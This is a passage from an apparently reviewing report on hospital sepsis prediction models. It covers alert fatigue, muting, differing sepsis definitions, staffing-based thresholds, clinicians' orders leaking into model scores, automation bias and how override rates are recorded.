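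In the prediction-level analysis, if a patient's score rises ten hours before sepsis begins and stays high, the first two hours count as false alerts, though most doctors would be glad of the extra warning. The time window used to classify alerts is also somewhat arbitrary. A hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watch list once and leaves them there has a workload closer to the patient-level figure, while one that sends a message every time the score is high has a workload closer to the prediction-level figure.

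Other groups have found better prediction-level results than Tuttle and colleagues did. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, the AUROC for sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference, and the averaging method may explain more. At the Boston hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and high scores were also much more common in the first two hours than later. Pooling scores from every stage of the stay raises the AUROC partly because sepsis and high scores are both concentrated early. Tuttle and colleagues instead calculated the AUROC separately for each hour and then averaged, which tests how well the model ranks patients who have been in hospital equally long. That test is harder and probably more relevant to a ward nurse choosing whom to see first.

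### How muting can hide an alert

The usual response to repeated alerts is to mute them. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after one fired, and the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Muting does not change the model's scores, so the drop must come from which alerts get through. For example, a patient arrives at eight in the morning with a fast pulse caused by pain. The alert fires, a nurse finds no sign of infection, and the system mutes alerts for the patient until four in the afternoon. At two o'clock the patient's temperature and score both jump, but the nurse gets no alert until four. If sepsis begins at five, she has one hour's warning instead of three. If it begins at half past three, she has no second warning. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that this is common, because patients who develop sepsis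 often trigger false alerts early on.

The 0.53 figure comes from one group of hospitals and an untuned model, and the muted results were unstable from hour to hour. The simulated muting was also crude, since it began whenever an alert fired, even if nobody had looked at the patient. COMPOSER and the SCREEN alert, described above, base the length of the muting on the clinician's answer, which at least ensures that someone has seen the patient before alerts are muted.

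In Wong and colleagues' simulation, muting greatly reduced the number of alerts at all four sites, but the PPV stayed low. Muting spares staff repeated alerts about the same patient but doesn't make the first alert more likely to be correct. A hospital could reduce the risk of missing a patient who gets worse during muting by letting an alert through whenever the score rises well above the level that triggered the last one. Neither study tested this, but it would have helped the patient with the two o'clock fever.

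### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Whether an alert counts as false depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition matters. They trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, ran it silently on 198,494 later visits, and compared the same scores with three definitions.

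The first definition, Sepsis-3, was the one used in training. The second, from the federal quality measure SEP-1, required two SIRS signs plus organ dysfunction. The third was the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally. It requires a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction at about the same time, so it leaves out many patients who got only a precautionary dose or two.

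| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best by the SEP-1 definition, but its PPV was higher by Sepsis-3, because more than twice as many patients met that definition. Supporters of the model could accurately quote an AUROC of 0.94 while critics quoted a PPV of 5.9%. The warning time also depends on the definition, because each one dates the onset of sepsis from a different event. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable unless the definitions match. The improvement from Epic's first model to its second is better supported, because Wong and colleagues judged both by Sepsis-3.

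The model's measured performance also depends on the mix of patients. In 68% of the visits, the patient was seen in the emergency department and went home, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis by Sepsis-3. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore comes from giving low scores to people who were never very ill, and emergency doctors rarely need help with them. Over an eight-hour window, the AUROC was also higher in the emergency department (0.90) than on the wards (0.82) or in intensive care (0.76).

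Dutta and colleagues could not fix the false alerts by raising the alert threshold. The positive predictive value never passed 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached.

### Do staff stop responding?

The Boston and Mass General Brigham results cannot show alert fatigue because both models ran silently, so nobody saw an alert. As evidence of fatigue, people usually quote the figure that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports this figure and treats it as a sign of fatigue and of the burden on workflow.

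AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports data presented by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven, showing that the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and that staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. The article attributes the 13% figure to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), but the main text of that paper does not contain it. The paper compares six scores for general deterioration at Yale New Haven Health and does not look at responses to sepsis alerts. Johnson is one of its co-authors, which may explain the citation error.

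AgileMD sells eCART, the tool Yale adopted instead, and its recap compares the 13% with a figure of over 90% for eCART. The two figures are hard to compare. The eCART figure is the share of patients with raised scores for whom nurses completed a screening step, in a programme where managers tracked completion. The 13% may be accurate, but it comes from a talk at a Sepsis Alliance webinar, and the recap does not specify who received the alerts or what counted as acknowledging one.

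Even taken at face value, the 13% response rate is a single measurement, so it cannot show fatigue, which is a decline over time. The staff may have ignored the alerts from the first day. They may have gone to see the patient without clicking anything, or the alerts may have reached people who were not looking after that patient. If the alerts at Yale were about as accurate as those in the 2021 Michigan study, roughly one in eight was true, so staff who acknowledged only the true alerts would also have had a response rate of about 13%. Nobody thinks this happened, but a low response rate alone cannot rule it out.

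Older research on drug warnings and reminders came closer to testing fatigue itself. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations. One is overload, where clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. A hospital should cut uninformative alerts if the problem is overload, but would do better to retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

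Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. These clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccination, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each extra reminder they typically received per visit, and by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

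To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, each for at least six months. Acceptance did not decline over time. In an earlier study that they cite, however, responses to a pop-up asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire more easily of requests to help with research than of reminders about a patient's care.

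This study favors the overload theory, but the evidence has a weakness. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccination, it comes back at the next visit. Some of the link between repeated reminders and low acceptance may therefore exist because ignoring reminders causes repeats. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the reminders, which fits poorly with a simple overload account. The drug warnings were of little use for testing either theory, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

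Earlier evidence is mixed on whether the number of alerts affects how often clinicians override them. Ancker and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians overrode fewer alerts after a hospital removed irrelevant ones, and an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. More recent research on wearable monitors more strongly supports the idea that false alarms cause fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Some linked frequent, unspecific alarms directly to weaker responses, and in some hospitals staff had deliberately switched alarms off or avoided them. The effect may be much smaller for a well-designed sepsis system, because an alert that a San Diego nurse sees every 18 days is less of a nuisance than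 a monitor that sounds all day.

Staff can also ignore alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Others described dismissing a pop-up because it appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose. A log would record both as non-response. Better timing would help the staff who were busy with something else, but those who don't rely on the alerts would first need a reason to trust them.

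### Local thresholds

The simplest remedy is for each hospital to test the model on its own patients and then choose its own threshold. By Wong and colleagues' 60% standard, Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 was too high for Michigan, where it would have missed more cases, and too low for Emory, where it would have sent extra false alerts.

A single threshold may not suit a whole hospital. Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all visits, but the best score for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. At 18, the model caught 69% of sepsis cases in that group. It also flagged 36% of all patients in the group as high-risk, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis.

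A threshold can also go out of date. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped in the early months of the pandemic, although the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. Fierce Healthcare put the rise at 43% and said it may have contributed to alert fatigue, which is again an inference from the number of alerts. But staff did have more alerts to deal with at a difficult time, and a hospital that checked its alert volume every month would have noticed the rise quickly.

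Local thresholds are easy to set and worth having, but they only adjust the trade-off between missed cases and false alerts.

### Thresholds set by staff capacity

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, approach the choice from the other end, by asking how many patients staff have time to check. They worked with NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group that was considering Epic's score for its sepsis alerts. There, a physician assistant covers about 200 patients in a shift. The researchers assumed that this person would want to check any given patient with a probability of 10% without an alert, for instance because a colleague asks, and 60% with one. The expected number of checks is then:

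checks wanted = 200 × (0.1 + 0.5 × share of patients flagged)

Suppose staff have time for 40 checks. If the system flags the top 20% of scores, the formula gives exactly 40 checks. The flagged group includes 66% of the patients who will develop sepsis in the next eight hours, so a patient with oncoming sepsis has a 43% chance of being checked (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66).

If the hospital lowers the threshold to flag the top 40%, the flags include 78% of the sepsis cases, but the physician assistant now has 60 checks to make and time for only 40. If the patients who get checked are chosen at random, the probability that a patient with oncoming sepsis is checked is two-thirds of 49%, or about 33%. The lower threshold therefore flags more sepsis cases, but the physician assistant checks fewer of them.

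Chan and colleagues ran a simulation with records from 85,160 hospital stays and found that a hospital should flag just enough patients to fill the time available for checks. When time is very short, it should still flag the highest-scoring patients, about 8% with the Epic score, because otherwise the few checks go to patients who came to attention for other reasons. Fixed thresholds reached up to 40% fewer patients with sepsis than the best threshold.

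The simulation also adds to the case against choosing a model by its AUROC. The researchers trained a competing model with an AUROC of 0.806, lower than the Epic model's 0.826. When staff could check only 10 to 30 patients, the competing model found up to 22.8% more sepsis cases because it ranked the patients near the top of the list more accurately. Ranking errors further down the list don't matter when staff have no time to check those patients.

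The 10% and 60% are estimates from a clinician at the hospital, and nobody has yet tried the rule on a ward. The calculation also leaves out fatigue, since a flagged patient has the same 60% chance whether the system flags ten patients or a hundred. If clinicians respond less as alerts multiply, as Ancker and colleagues' results suggest, flagging too many patients is worse than the simulation implies.

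If the alert threshold changes with staffing, the same patient might trigger an alert on a Tuesday but not on a short-staffed Sunday. Some managers will find that hard to defend. But a fixed threshold doesn't get the Sunday patient seen either if nobody has time to answer the alert, and it makes the shortage harder to spot.

### Better information for uncertain cases

To have fewer false alerts without missing more sepsis, a hospital needs a better model or better data. The first version of COMPOSER partly achieved this by refusing to score unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* reports its developers' test in an outside emergency department, where it produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network. Staff would have had far fewer interruptions, but because the PPV was almost the same (13.4% against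 13.0%), they would have had little more reason to believe any particular alert.

Doctors' notes contain information that vital signs and laboratory results do not, such as a cough that began last week or a scan that shows a clot in the lung. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a version of COMPOSER that also uses these notes. It still sends an alert straight away if the risk score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where most alerts had been false, a language model first picks out signs and symptoms from the notes. A separate calculator uses these to rank 19 possible conditions, including heart failure, pancreatitis and severe sepsis. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes point to a suspected bacterial infection.

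In a six-week silent trial at two emergency departments in San Diego, the PPV rose from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would have dropped from about one every hour and a half to one every six hours. The division of labour seems to matter, because when the researchers asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, in a test on past records, the system's sensitivity fell to 34% and its PPV was 35%. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a current model might do better at the direct question.

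The PPV of 58% is probably too high. A patient without sepsis could trigger an alert if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but the researchers counted the alert as false only if sepsis ranked first. For patients who had sepsis, they counted any place in the top five as a success. The sensitivity is also too high because the study included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at some point, which left out patients with sepsis whom the model missed because they never reached that level.

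Some of the remaining false alerts may have been worth sending. Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. Such a patient may need antibiotics even without sepsis.

If the notes mention a suspected infection, the doctor who wrote them already suspected it. The system excludes patients who have received antibiotics, which removes the most obviously useless alerts. In the uncertain range, though, it sends an alert only when there is evidence that a clinician is already considering infection. Some of the gain in PPV may therefore come from replacing false alerts with correct alerts that tell clinicians nothing new.

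## Whether the clinician's judgement is independent of the model

Hospitals leave the decision to a clinician partly because they expect the clinician to catch the model's mistakes. That expectation rests on three premises:

1. The clinician has information that the model lacks.
2. The clinician weighs this information separately from the score.
3. The clinician refuses the alert when this information points the other way.

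A doctor who agrees with an alert has given a real second opinion if all three conditions hold. Otherwise, the agreement may add very little, because either the alert was based on the doctor's own judgement or the doctor was following the alert.

Clinicians know things that are not in the record. The doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS repeatedly mentioned what they could see at the bedside. But much of what clinicians know or suspect also reaches the model through the tests and treatments they order.

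### Orders that reveal suspicion

When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, the orders appear in the record before any test results. If a model uses these orders as inputs, a patient's score can rise because the doctor suspects sepsis, even though nobody has measured any change in the patient.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic model's performance depended on such orders. They collected its scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs.

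| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Also before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% |
| Also before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 5% |

Before staff had ordered anything, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so staff would have done as well by checking patients at random. The model also flagged only 20% of the sepsis cases at this stage, so the absence of an alert was not reassuring.

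Blood cultures made the most difference of any single kind of order. Counting only the scores from before the first fluid order barely changed the AUROC (0.61), but counting only those from before the first culture order brought it close to chance, probably because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the criteria. The usual way of testing a model counts every score up to the onset of sepsis, so it includes many from after a doctor became suspicious.

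These results are AUROCs, which measure how well the model ranks patients, but people often misquote them as percentages of patients. The University of Michigan's press release said that the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". Mirugwe repeats the 87% and gives the next two figures as 63% and 53%, although the second AUROC is 0.62. The model flagged 79% of sepsis patients over the whole stay and 38% before they met the criteria.

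Losing the orders explains only part of the fall in accuracy. A record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Very roughly, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from having less and earlier data, and 0.06 from losing the orders.

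The method was also somewhat biased against the model. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of those without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours and so had far longer to reach a high score.

### A shortcut that passes the usual checks

Researchers routinely check prediction models for leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that these checks miss. If a doctor orders cultures at 2:00, the order is legitimately in the record when the model runs at 2:15, and it may well improve the prediction. But this doesn't show that the model would have done as well if no doctor had suspected an infection.

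Training encourages the shortcut because it favours any input that reduces the average error, whether the input reflects the patient's body or a doctor's opinion. An order is especially useful because it condenses an examination and years of experience into one entry. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which the models had administrative data and records of staff activity, but no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that had the full record.

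The problem seems much smaller for Epic's second model, since its AUROC at four health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers stopped counting at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

Yang and colleagues also work out when a score tells a clinician nothing new. Let W be whether the patient has sepsis, B the clinician's existing view, A the recorded orders and V the model's other inputs. The score, S, is calculated from V and A. If the orders carry no information about the patient beyond what is already in B and V, then

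I(W; S | V, B) = 0

The left-hand side is the information the score adds about sepsis for someone who already knows V and B. It is zero even if the score is very accurate.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have similar vital signs and 39 of them have sepsis. A doctor suspects sepsis in 100 patients and is right about 30. She orders cultures for 80 of the 100, including 24 of the 30 with sepsis, and for nobody else. If a model fires on every culture order, 30% of its alerts are correct (24 of 80), compared with 3.9% for patients picked at random. But the doctor's suspicions were already right 30% of the time, so the alert should not change her mind.

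If she doesn't realise this and treats the alert as independent evidence with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%, she will multiply the odds of sepsis by 3.5 (0.60 ÷ 0.17). Her estimate will then rise from 30% to 60% solely because of her own order.

An emergency doctor at Duke described something similar in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The doctor said that "every single time I order blood cultures", a Sepsis Watch nurse would phone about the patient an hour later. The doctor ordered the cultures because they were thinking about infection, but they were not worried enough to start the full sepsis treatment. This is one person's impression, though it fits a model that updated its scores every hour.

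### Early by the definition, late for the doctor

A model can give hours of warning before sepsis and still be late. Yang and colleagues split the warning time into two parts:

time from alert to sepsis = time from alert to clinician's suspicion + time from suspicion to sepsis

If a doctor orders cultures at one o'clock, the alert fires at two and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at six, the warning time is four hours. But the time from alert to suspicion is minus one hour, because the doctor was already suspicious when ordering the cultures. Yang and colleagues show that a model could have a perfect AUROC and a long warning time even if every alert came after the doctor's suspicion.

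Sepsis alerts may often come after the clinician has already acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the second Epic model's median warning came 3.4 hours before patients met that definition. The patients were different, and people reading a written case are probably quicker to think of sepsis than people on a busy ward. Even so, a good doctor could easily have acted before a warning that comes only three or four hours ahead.

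Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, also heard clinicians complain that Epic's sepsis module alerted them too late. An emergency doctor said that relying strictly on the tool would put the department "three to four hours behind" its own diagnoses. Hospital policy still required staff to answer these late alerts. The researchers interviewed only six clinicians, whom they found through colleagues and referrals, but all six had ended up ignoring the score.

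A clinician who ignores every alert is completely independent of the model, but rejects every correct alert as well as every wrong one.

### Automation bias

The clinician's judgement can also depend on the model through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own evidence points against it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study, cites research in which advice from AI influenced people's final decisions significantly more than advice from humans did.

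Experience seems to affect how clinicians respond to advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, summarise earlier experiments in which novices relied too much on wrong advice, while experienced clinicians often dismissed advice whether it was good or bad.

A larger experiment on sepsis treatment had more encouraging results. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall the recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions, but they were significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with advice from this system in one of three forms.

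Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendation would have led to the optimal treatment in only 31.8%. The physicians must therefore have often rejected or corrected bad advice, as hospitals want human reviewers to do.

Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. This is surprising, because designers often soften advice to give clinicians more room to think. Perhaps these physicians did worse because a definite recommendation is easier to disagree with.

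These percentages do not show how the physicians would have done without advice. They also come from specialists deciding how to treat sepsis, whereas someone responding to an alert has to judge whether the patient has sepsis, and may be a junior nurse with several other patients. If novices do rely more on wrong advice, a hospital should not expect every recipient to catch as many errors as these specialists did.

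### Do explanations help?

The usual remedy for blind trust is to show clinicians the reasons behind a recommendation. In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. The model was trained on past intensive care records divided into four-hour steps. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states and recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates will best reduce deaths for that state. Critics object that its recommendations often differ from what bedside clinicians believe is right.

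Researchers built a display called the AI Clinician Explorer and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using it to make decisions about real cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions and improved their opinion of the AI, but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. The higher confidence could be a problem when the advice is bad, because earlier studies found that explanations tend to raise trust even when the model is wrong.

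Henry and colleagues found that time pressure kept TREWS users from exploring features such as the starred measurements. None of the 13 doctors and 7 nurses fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly assumed that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They said that understanding the logic of a particular alert would not change their decision. They trusted the system because they had watched it work on different kinds of patient, or because a colleague or head of department had recommended it.

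Reasons given for an alert may help a nurse argue against it, but there is much less evidence that they help anyone notice when the alert is wrong.

### Ignoring, accepting and negotiating

The TREWS doctors were sure that they stayed in charge. They said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not sway them, and that they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Several still worried about over-reliance, mostly by other people. One had seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing".

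Confidence of this kind is hard to check by interview, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Watching them decide is more informative. In the AI Clinician study, the clinicians fell into four groups. Some ignored the advice in every case. Others considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole, and a third group relied on some part of it every time. The rest negotiated by following one part of a recommendation, adjusting another and perhaps delaying another. For example, a clinician might accept the vasopressor dose but give less fluid and reassess in an hour.

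Negotiation is a reasonable way to use imperfect advice, but it makes agreement with the model a matter of degree. The patient finally gets a compromise between the model's plan and the clinician's own, and nobody has tested that treatment.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked more closely at how advice affects clinicians' decisions. They joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without. The displays combined eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, risk scores, recommended plans and what clinicians had done for the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database.

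A cue could change a decision without recommending anything. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. All the displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and 9 gave them. Of the 6 who saw none, 1 considered them. The comparison group is small, so chance may explain some of the difference, and nobody knows whether diuretics would have helped this patient. But many of these physicians were not weighing the evidence independently of the display, since it had prompted them to consider diuretics.

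Physicians rarely adopted a plan that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only when something surprising on the display led them to a new explanation of the case. All six who saw a recommendation to wean one patient off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most physicians favoured that step whatever display they had, so the six acceptances are weak evidence that the recommendation influenced them.

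For another patient, a flag on the display led physicians away from the plan that the model's data favoured, which was to give no fluid. The flag noted a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid, but the case notes described a recent scan that showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked further, decided that the valve problem was over and concluded that the patient could take more fluid. None of the six physicians without a display gave more than a litre. The flag was useful because it alerted physicians to a contradiction, which they resolved themselves.

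The cues about other clinicians' choices are more troubling. In four cases, a physician dropped a plan after seeing that few others had done the same. For a third patient, every physician who saw that most clinicians had not used vasopressors gave fluid instead. All the choices came from one academic medical centre, so if its doctors shared a bad habit, the display would pass it on, even though it looks to the physician like a second opinion from many doctors.

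Participants often agreed with a cue and then denied that it had influenced them. They may have been right, but the denials are a reason to be cautious about the TREWS doctors' confidence that alerts did not sway them.

### SepsisLab and the next test

The six clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study also complained that Epic's score did not help them decide what to do next. The researchers responded by building SepsisLab, a prototype that shows how uncertain its prediction is and suggests which laboratory test to order.

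SepsisLab estimates a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours. It treats a prediction as uncertain when the following quantity, called entropy, passes a set limit:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of sepsis. Entropy is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Much of the uncertainty comes from tests that nobody has done yet. The software fills each gap with many plausible values drawn at random, recalculates the risk each time and measures how widely the answers spread. The screen shows this spread as a grey band around the predicted risk. The software then estimates how much narrower the band would be, on average, if staff knew the result of a particular test, and lists the five most useful tests. A doctor can click on lactate, for instance, and see its expected effect before ordering the test.

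Zhang and colleagues tested the method on past intensive care records. The AUROC was 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the software selected, and 0.90 with all of them. The gain from so few tests is impressive, but it does not show that the software chooses better than a doctor would. The software could choose only among tests that the patients' doctors had ordered, so its selections still depended partly on their judgement.

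The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on ten cases from the database, in sessions of about half an hour. All of them liked the test suggestions. One told the researchers "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs", which is not clearly a sign of independent judgement. The study did not involve live patients or measure whether SepsisLab led doctors to better tests, earlier diagnoses or fewer deaths.

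The grey band covers only the uncertainty from missing results. If the model is wrong about a certain kind of patient, more tests could narrow the band around the wrong answer. Still, a new lactate result adds information for both the doctor and the model, so requesting one is a better use of the software than repeating a warning.

### When a second opinion adds information

An alert adds information when it depends on something the clinician does not yet know. A test result may have come back while the doctor was with another patient, or several busy nurses may have missed a slow change in blood pressure. An alert based on one person's suspicion can still be useful to another. If a triage nurse ordered the lactate test and the doctor has not met the patient, the doctor learns of the nurse's worry through the alert. Yang and colleagues accept that passing on existing judgement in this way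 can be valuable.

If the score rose mainly because of the doctor's own culture order, the alert gives that doctor no new information. A hospital could prevent some double counting by showing on the alert which recent orders raised the score and who placed them.

The clinician's answer needs the same scrutiny. A doctor who examines the patient before confirming an alert gives the hospital a second opinion, but one who only rereads the chart that the model has already scored adds little. A rejection of the alert is most informative when the doctor can name a finding that is missing from the record. One clinician told the researchers on the intensive care rounds that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". Doctors can create this kind of evidence by giving a small amount of fluid and watching how the patient responds.

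A hospital can measure how often its alerts come before anyone suspects sepsis. Yang and colleagues propose a demanding version of this test for models meant to notice a change in a patient before clinicians do. Reviewers who don't know the outcome read each record as it stood at successive moments and judge whether the change was already recognisable. Researchers then compare the model's scores with these judgements and check whether the alert came before the first sign of suspicion in the record. The model should run in silent mode during the test, because visible alerts would themselves make staff suspicious. Yang and colleagues report no results from it.

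A simpler check would compare the time of each alert with the time of the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order, but it is weakened because some orders are routine. In Kamran and colleagues' study, lactate was the first relevant order in 47% of sepsis stays, and 38% of lactate orders came from an order set, so some may not have reflected any particular suspicion.

The surest way to keep a clinician's judgement independent of the model is to record it before showing the model's advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a 2024 simulation study, physicians examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for each of six sepsis patients before they saw what the AI recommended. On a ward, a doctor could enter an estimate before opening the score. Some physicians in the reasoning-cue study wanted to work in this order anyway, and one said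 "I still want to look through first myself". This order suits patients whom a doctor is already assessing, but it cannot work for a patient nobody is worried about, because the alert is useful then only if it comes before the doctor's assessment.

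## What counts as an override and how it is recorded

Hospitals seldom ask for a doctor's opinion before showing the alert, so they usually have only the doctor's response to it. They often reduce those responses to one figure, the override rate.

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an alert. A hospital can be sure an override occurred only if it knows that the clinician saw the alert, was responsible for the patient and decided against acting on it. Override rates often include responses that don't meet these conditions.

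| What the clinician does | Example | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | Examines a breathless patient and concludes that the cause is heart failure | Yes |
| Postpones | Waits for a lactate result before answering | Not yet |
| Is already treating the patient | Ordered antibiotics an hour before the alert | No, the clinician agrees with the alert but learned nothing from it |
| Is not responsible for the patient | Opens the chart to plan a hip operation | No, the alert reached the wrong person |
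| Closes the window | Clicks the alert away and reads the chart | Impossible to tell |
| Does not respond | Never opens the alert | No, there is no known decision |
| Treats without answering | Orders cultures and antibiotics from the usual screen | No, the treatment is what the alert called for |

A doctor who disagrees with an alert may disagree about the diagnosis or the treatment. For example, a doctor may accept that a patient has sepsis but withhold fluid because of a weak heart, or may reject sepsis and still give antibiotics for pneumonia. A log that offers only "confirm" and "dismiss" records the doctor's view of the diagnosis but not the treatment decision.

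### Why staff dismiss alerts

For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses who used the first Epic model at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago. These clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment. Their other three main reasons did not involve disagreement with the model: the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, they were in the middle of something urgent, or they were not on the patient's primary team.

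The design of the pop-up made the records even harder to interpret. Users could not review the patient's chart without leaving the alert, and they could not reopen the alert after closing it. One doctor always checked the chart independently before responding. A doctor who wants to check the chart first must therefore close the alert, just as a doctor who dismisses it without checking does.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. A survey at Penn State's teaching hospital in Hershey gives a rough idea, though the alert there used a rule based on SIRS signs rather than a trained model. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a pop-up that appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. The doctor could go on to the chart, open a page of sepsis orders,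 or record why the patient did not need treatment. The available reasons included a suspected non-infectious cause, very recent surgery and a plan for comfort care.

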